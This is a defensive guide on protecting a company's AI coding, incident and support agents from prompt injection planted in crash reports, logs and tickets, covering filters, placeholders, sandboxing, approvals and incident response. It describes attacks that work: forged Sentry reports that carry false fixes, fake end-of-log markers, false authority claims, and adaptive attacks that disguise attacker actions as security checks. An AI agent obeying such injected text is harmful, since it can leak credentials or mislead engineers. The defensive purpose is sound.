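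But the relay's address is also in the page, so an outsider can send it a forged report. Sentry then receives that report from Larkfield's server, with a key that never leaked, so the report may look more trustworthy than it would without the relay. A relay is mainly useful for applying other controls, such as dropping fields that developers never use, shortening the rest and limiting how many events one shopping session may send.

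Limits do help against attacks that depend on volume, such as sending ten copies of a report to start Seer or causing a hundred errors in a minute to set off an alert. They should apply to each sender separately, because an outsider could deliberately use up a shared limit and so hide real crashes.

Deleting suspicious text on arrival also destroys evidence. It is usually better to store the full record and clean the copy that goes to the agent.

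### In the connector

The simplest change to a connector is to leave fields out. Larkfield's coding agents need the type of error and the chain of function calls, but they rarely need the tags or the names of context entries, where Tenet hid some of its text. Omitting those does little harm unless a bug depends on one of them. The error message is harder to leave out because it often explains the bug.

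If a field has to stay, the connector can mark its contents as text from outsiders. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how much this helps. They generated security logs, added forged text to the fields an attacker controls, and had GPT-4o-mini classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They used four kinds of forged text: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, fake end-of-log markers, and orders disguised as encoded data.

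They tried three simple defences. The first wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third used the tags and restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on average. The last column, recalculated from their results, covers only the false claims of authority and the fake endings.

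| Defence | All four kinds | The two kinds that mostly worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 51% |
| Tags | 17% | 33% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 13% | 23% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 12% | 24% |

Blunt orders and fake encoding almost never worked, and including them halves the averages in the first column. A real attacker would drop them after a few attempts. The best attack on summaries, a fake ending followed by a verdict, still succeeded 38% of the time against fixed answers. When the task was to classify logs, fixed answers also did worse than tags alone against false authority, with attacks succeeding 33% of the time compared with 15%. The study tested one small, older model on artificial logs, so it is more useful for identifying the worst attacks and tasks than for predicting success rates at another company.

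Tags fail partly because the sender can write tags too. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend escaping to prevent this, and they want software to escape again when it prints the model's report, so that a crafted file name can't change the report's layout.

A label is also worthless if it is part of the text, because an outsider can forge it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a simple check of the text's source in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have caught. The fix was to rely on the harness, the program that runs the agent's tools and assembles the model's prompts. The harness can identify which tool call produced each reply and store the source separately from the reply.

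### Placeholders instead of outsiders' words

Pasquini and colleagues tested a stronger defence, AIOpsShield, against their own log attack. It sits between the monitoring system and the agent to keep any text written by outsiders from reaching the agent.

During set-up, it runs a marker test on every form, header and address it can find in the application, to learn which fields of the logs, metrics and traces an outsider can fill. A language model then writes a pattern to find each of those fields in similar records, and a program checks that the pattern works on several random strings.

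When the agent later asks for logs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders. If an attacker enters a false diagnosis as a user name and the login fails, the agent sees a failed login by User#12. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one name caused 40 of the errors. The original text stays in the logs for people to read.

Set-up produced 84 patterns for the demonstration social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the shop. With the patterns in place, none of the attacks worked. The agent was also almost as useful, succeeding in 17 of 36 runs on the twelve genuine faults with the placeholders, compared with 18 of 36 without them.

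These are the best results for any control in this section, but the test favoured the defence. The defence looked for fields with the same crawler and request-sending program as the attack, so the test could not reveal a field that both missed. Pasquini and colleagues reply that a defender knows the source code and can add whatever the crawler missed. That is fair, as long as someone does this after every release. AIOpsShield changes only records that match a known pattern, so it leaves a new kind of log line unchanged until it has a pattern for it. A more cautious design would hold back any free text it doesn't recognise.

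The genuine faults were wrong network ports and missing database users, which an agent can diagnose without knowing what visitors typed. A crash that happens only when a surname contains an apostrophe would be harder to diagnose without that text. Placeholders therefore work well for server logs but less well for crash reports. They are no use for support tickets, because the agent has to read what the customer wrote to handle the request.

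### Separating the reader from the actor

If an agent has to read text from strangers, the team must restrict what else it can access or do. Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an unsupervised session to have at most two of the rule's three properties, and Meta gives an example of each pair.

- A travel assistant reads the open web and knows the customer's private details. A person confirms every booking, and the assistant opens only addresses that came from trusted sources, never addresses it has put together itself.
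- A research assistant reads the web and sends requests to any site. Its browser has no stored logins, so there is little to steal.
- An internal coding agent can change production systems. It reads only material whose author the company has checked.

Larkfield's coding agents can't follow the third example while they read the Sentry queue, because a crash report has no author to check. They fit the second example, which means working without access to secrets.

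A session may also change from one pair to another. For instance, it could begin on the web and lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Meta makes this a one-way switch, which is sensible because whatever the agent read earlier is still in its context.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. This is a large gap for an incident agent, because an engineer who believes a false diagnosis at night may carry out the attacker's repair by hand, even if the agent has no permission to change anything.

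A team can also split the work between two sessions. The first reads the outsider's text and has no access to secrets or to tools that can do harm. It then reports to a second session, which has those tools but never sees the text. The split fails if the first session reports in prose, since it may contain the attacker's instruction. In Tenet's second attack, Seer passed on the forged fix as its own conclusion.

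The handover should therefore consist of fixed fields. At Larkfield, the reading session could return the issue number, an error type from a list and the name of a function that exists in the source code, and the second session would start from those. An outsider could still send the second session to the wrong function and waste the run, but would have no field in which to write a command. The second session would also have less detail, so a developer would have to handle the unusual bugs.

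Researchers have built versions of this into the harness. Shah and Kathrotia describe one system, FIDES, that can store tool output in a variable that the main model can use without reading the contents. Another, RTBAS, stopped every targeted attack with only a small loss of usefulness when tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in agents' tasks. However, a good score on AgentDojo has been misleading before, as the section on model resistance explains.

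### Network, files and credentials

For coding agents, NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory: no network connections to arbitrary sites, no writing outside the project folder, and no writing to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. The network limit blocks most ways of sending data out if it also restricts DNS lookups to trusted servers. The two write limits keep an attacker from leaving something behind that runs later, outside the sandbox.

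NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. An agent's own settings can block a command before it starts, but they can't control what a permitted program does next, so an attacker only has to find an allowed program that will launch a forbidden one. Limits in the operating system apply to both programs.

The limits burden developers, who must ask for access whenever a project needs a new site. They also fail when the list of allowed sites is carelessly chosen. Vaughan's sample settings for Codex allow only the npm registry and GitHub's API. Tenet's package came from npm, so these settings would have let it in. They would have stopped it from reporting to Tenet's server, but a hostile package that found a GitHub token could send stolen data to the attacker through GitHub. A company can close the npm gap with an internal copy of the registry that contains only packages it has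 approved.

Secrets should also stay out of the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends having a program outside the sandbox inject the key into approved requests, so that the agent never sees it. This prevents theft of the key but not its misuse, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can still request anything the key permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one resource, with a second check at the resource. For example, a code repository can refuse any change that a colleague hasn't reviewed, whatever token the agent presents.

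### Approvals that people still read

The most common control is asking a person to approve each risky action. NVIDIA warns that developers get used to the prompts and start approving them without reading. NVIDIA also considers it inadequate to let one approval cover later actions of the same kind, because an attacker's connection could follow the harmless one that the developer approved.

These two warnings conflict, because asking every time produces more prompts and makes approving them more of a habit. NVIDIA deals with this by making most decisions in advance. The company blocks access to the most sensitive files, and no user can override the block. Ordinary work inside the project folder needs no approval, and a short list covers known exceptions. Everything else stays blocked until a person approves that specific case. If this cuts a developer's prompts from fifty a day to two, there's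 a fair chance they will read both.

The approval prompt also needs enough detail for the approver to judge the action, and a familiar tool name alone provides very little. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination of any data. For an action that follows from a crash report, Larkfield could add the report's original text and a note that it came from an unknown browser.

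A team's approval of a connector doesn't protect against later changes to it. An update may add a write action to a connector that used to be read-only, and OpenAI recommends leaving new actions off until their owner has reviewed them.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for these controls. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the files in which developers give coding agents standing rules. Depending on the set of files, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. They also cite a test in which programs that condense long conversations kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. A warning from the start of the session may therefore be gone when the agent reads the forged report.

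Tenet's free hardening tool, Agent-JackStop, is one of these agent-side controls. Forkast describes it as a set of ready-made settings. Neither Forkast nor Hackread nor SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports an independent test, so a team should treat it as a sensible starting point from a vendor and try it in an isolated session. The team should also make sure the agent can't edit the settings.

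Vaughan's guide shows why such trials are worthwhile. One of its scripts is meant to reject Sentry reports that contain shell commands. But the script checks the agent's request before it goes to Sentry, so it misses the forged text, which arrives in the reply.

### What a model's own resistance is worth

Models have become better at refusing crude attacks. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from older research. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but GPT-4o-mini obeyed none of them. Newer models probably resist more kinds of attack, and the system card published with a new model may report how often the model follows injected instructions.

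A team needs to know how the testers chose the attacks to interpret such a rate. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods suited to each. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The attacks run in a loop in which a program writes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next text. In some versions another language model suggests the changes, and in others it learns from the scores. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

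Two of the defences resemble what a connector or a cautious developer might do. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following it. AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text presented the attacker's actions as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the check appears to be part of carrying out the request.

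The attackers in this study had a lot of computing power and could see the result of every attempt. An outsider who writes to Larkfield's Sentry project usually sees no results, but can rehearse on their own copy of the same coding agent. The study was designed to test whether a defence can be broken at all, not to estimate how much effort a real attacker would need. Neither the 95% nor the 1% is a forecast for Larkfield.

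A low attack success rate in a system card is still good news, because it means that a text copied from a blog post and sent to thousands of companies will fail at most of them. If the testers used a fixed list of texts, however, the rate applies only to that list. A team should look for results against attackers who could adapt, the number of attempts those attackers had, and tests that used false facts as well as disguised orders. Even a very good result shouldn't determine how much an agent can reach. OpenAI, which sells such models, wants the limits on an agent to keep working when the agent is "mistaken or misaligned".

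### Linking a record to an action

When a developer's cloud key is stolen, the investigator has to trace the theft back to a crash report that may be weeks old, which is possible only if four kinds of record share identifiers.

1. The submission: the number of the Sentry event, ticket or log line, with the time and whatever the service knows about the sender.
2. The tool's reply: the session and tool call that fetched the record, the record's number, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text.
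3. The action: the command or request, its destination, the credential it used and who approved it.
4. The effect: what actually changed in the other system.

OpenAI's list of minimum fields covers most of the last two, along with the person who started the work and the agent's task. Teams are most likely to lack the second kind of record. Shah and Kathrotia recommend having the harness create it, because a model can misreport what it has read, and keeping it in a store the agent can't change. Even the third kind is often incomplete. In one collection of agent logs they cite, approvals were rare and there were no timestamps.

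Full transcripts would make the investigation easier, but they contain customers' words and sometimes secrets. Larkfield can keep the identifiers and hashes in its ordinary logs and the full text in a store that few people can open. Any agent that reads that store also needs protection, because the forged text in it could still influence the agent.

Alarms are harder to design than records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking tool replies for unexpected fields, oversized text and instructions where the application expects data. It also suggests noting whether outside text comes last in the prompt, where a model is more likely to follow it. It is a position paper and gives no measured detection rates. These checks would catch clumsy attacks, but genuine crash reports that suggest a fix could set them off, and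 false diagnoses would probably go undetected.

Watching what a session does after it has read an outsider's text is more reliable. Few sessions that begin with a crash report have a reason to install an unknown package, look up a new domain or open the folder with cloud keys. Larkfield can also leave a fake cloud key where the agent would find it and treat any use of that key as an alarm, since there is almost no innocent reason to use it.

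### When a forged record turns up

Suppose a developer notices on Thursday afternoon that a crash report from Monday contains a strange "fix". At four sessions a day, up to 16 sessions have read it. Deleting the report, the natural reaction, would remove the best evidence and do nothing about those sessions.

The team first saves the raw record, with its number, time and sender details, somewhere no agent reads, which takes a minute or two. Then it stops the readers by pausing the automations and disconnecting Sentry from the coding agents, and hides the report from any reader it can't pause. It does the same for the copies in Slack and Jira.

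OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate jobs. A token that the agent has already passed to another service can keep working after the session ends, and revoking the token doesn't stop a program that is already running. The team has to do both and then check that the old credentials fail. Cline's experience with the wrong npm token shows that a page listing no active tokens doesn't prove the old credentials have stopped working.

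The team then traces what the agent did in each of the 16 sessions after it received the report, including any change it proposed that a developer has since accepted. The team also searches the agents' memories. It should separate attempts that a control blocked from actions that succeeded, because only the successful actions call for repairs.

If a session ran the attacker's program, the team replaces every credential the program could have reached, whether or not anyone has seen it used. The team does the same if it can't tell from the records what a session did. Replacing all those credentials takes a lot of work, and avoiding it when it isn't needed is probably the best reason to keep the records.

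Developers should continue their work in new sessions, because rewinding the old conversation may not be enough. Some model servers keep working state from the part the user removed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on openly available models in which this leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a long session open.

The team does not replace the DSN, though it would replace a private key at once. Before reconnecting the agents, it writes down the conditions that must be met, such as a working filter or a new limit. OpenAI recommends practising all of these steps before an agent gets broad powers. A team will learn a lot from the practice if it has never revoked 40 developers' tokens in an afternoon.

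### Larkfield's three controls

Larkfield could justify a dozen controls but has the staff to introduce only three this quarter. It uses its ranking of the agents to choose them, and prefers limits that work even if the model obeys an attacker's instructions.

The first is for the coding agents. Any session that reads Sentry or portal tickets now runs in a closed-off container that the team deletes afterwards. The container holds one project and no stored keys. From it, the agent can reach Sentry, the ticket system, the model's service, an internal copy of npm and one repository, where it can propose changes but not merge them. Developers lose some convenience, mostly because the agent can no longer test against the company's cloud account.

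The second is for the service-desk assistant, which used to search every customer's tickets. It now handles each ticket in a fresh session and can search only the tickets of the customer who filed it. If it follows a stranger's instructions, it can reveal only that stranger's own correspondence. E-mailed tickets reach Jira without the sender's address, which an outsider could fake anyway, so for those tickets the assistant can use only the published help pages. Support staff no longer get useful suggestions from other customers' cases and have to search those cases by hand.

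The third is a set of placeholders for the incident agent. They replace everything that visitors can write in the server logs and in the reports from customers' browsers.

The team then repeats the marker test. A marker from a failed login no longer appears in the logs that the incident agent reads, but it does appear in the title of a PagerDuty alert. Datadog had copied the latest error message into the alert, and the alert bypassed the new filter. The team removes the message from the alert template and tests again.

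The team can test the container without a model. A short script inside it tries to open an outside address, look up an unknown domain, read a dummy key on the laptop and change the agent's settings. The operating system applies its rules the same way each time, so the team learns more from one careful pass for each set-up than from hundreds of runs with a model.

| Pair | Before | After | What an outsider could still do |
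|---|---|---|---|
| Storefront DSN – coding agents | Live | Contained | Get bad code into a proposed change |
| Portal – coding agents | Live | Contained | The same |
| Browser-monitoring token – incident agent | Live | Closed | Use a field that has no placeholder yet |
| Server logs – incident agent | Live | Closed | The same |
| PagerDuty key – incident agent | Live | Live | Mislead the agent through an old forged alert |
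| Portal – service-desk assistant | Live | Contained | Get a ticket the wrong label |
| Support mailbox – service-desk assistant | Live | Contained | Have a false answer sent to a customer whose address they faked |

"Contained" means that the text still reaches the agent but can't cause the worst outcomes. The four contained pairs also depend on people, because a reviewer has to read the proposed changes and developers have to run the agent inside the container. If a developer runs it outside, the pair becomes live again on that laptop. Larkfield therefore withdraws the old Sentry permissions and scans the laptops every month.

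The PagerDuty pair stays live because placeholders would make an alert meaningless, and nobody has yet read the two years of incidents from when the key was public. The head of operations has until the end of the month to read them. Until then, the incident agent isn't allowed to restart services or undo deployments.
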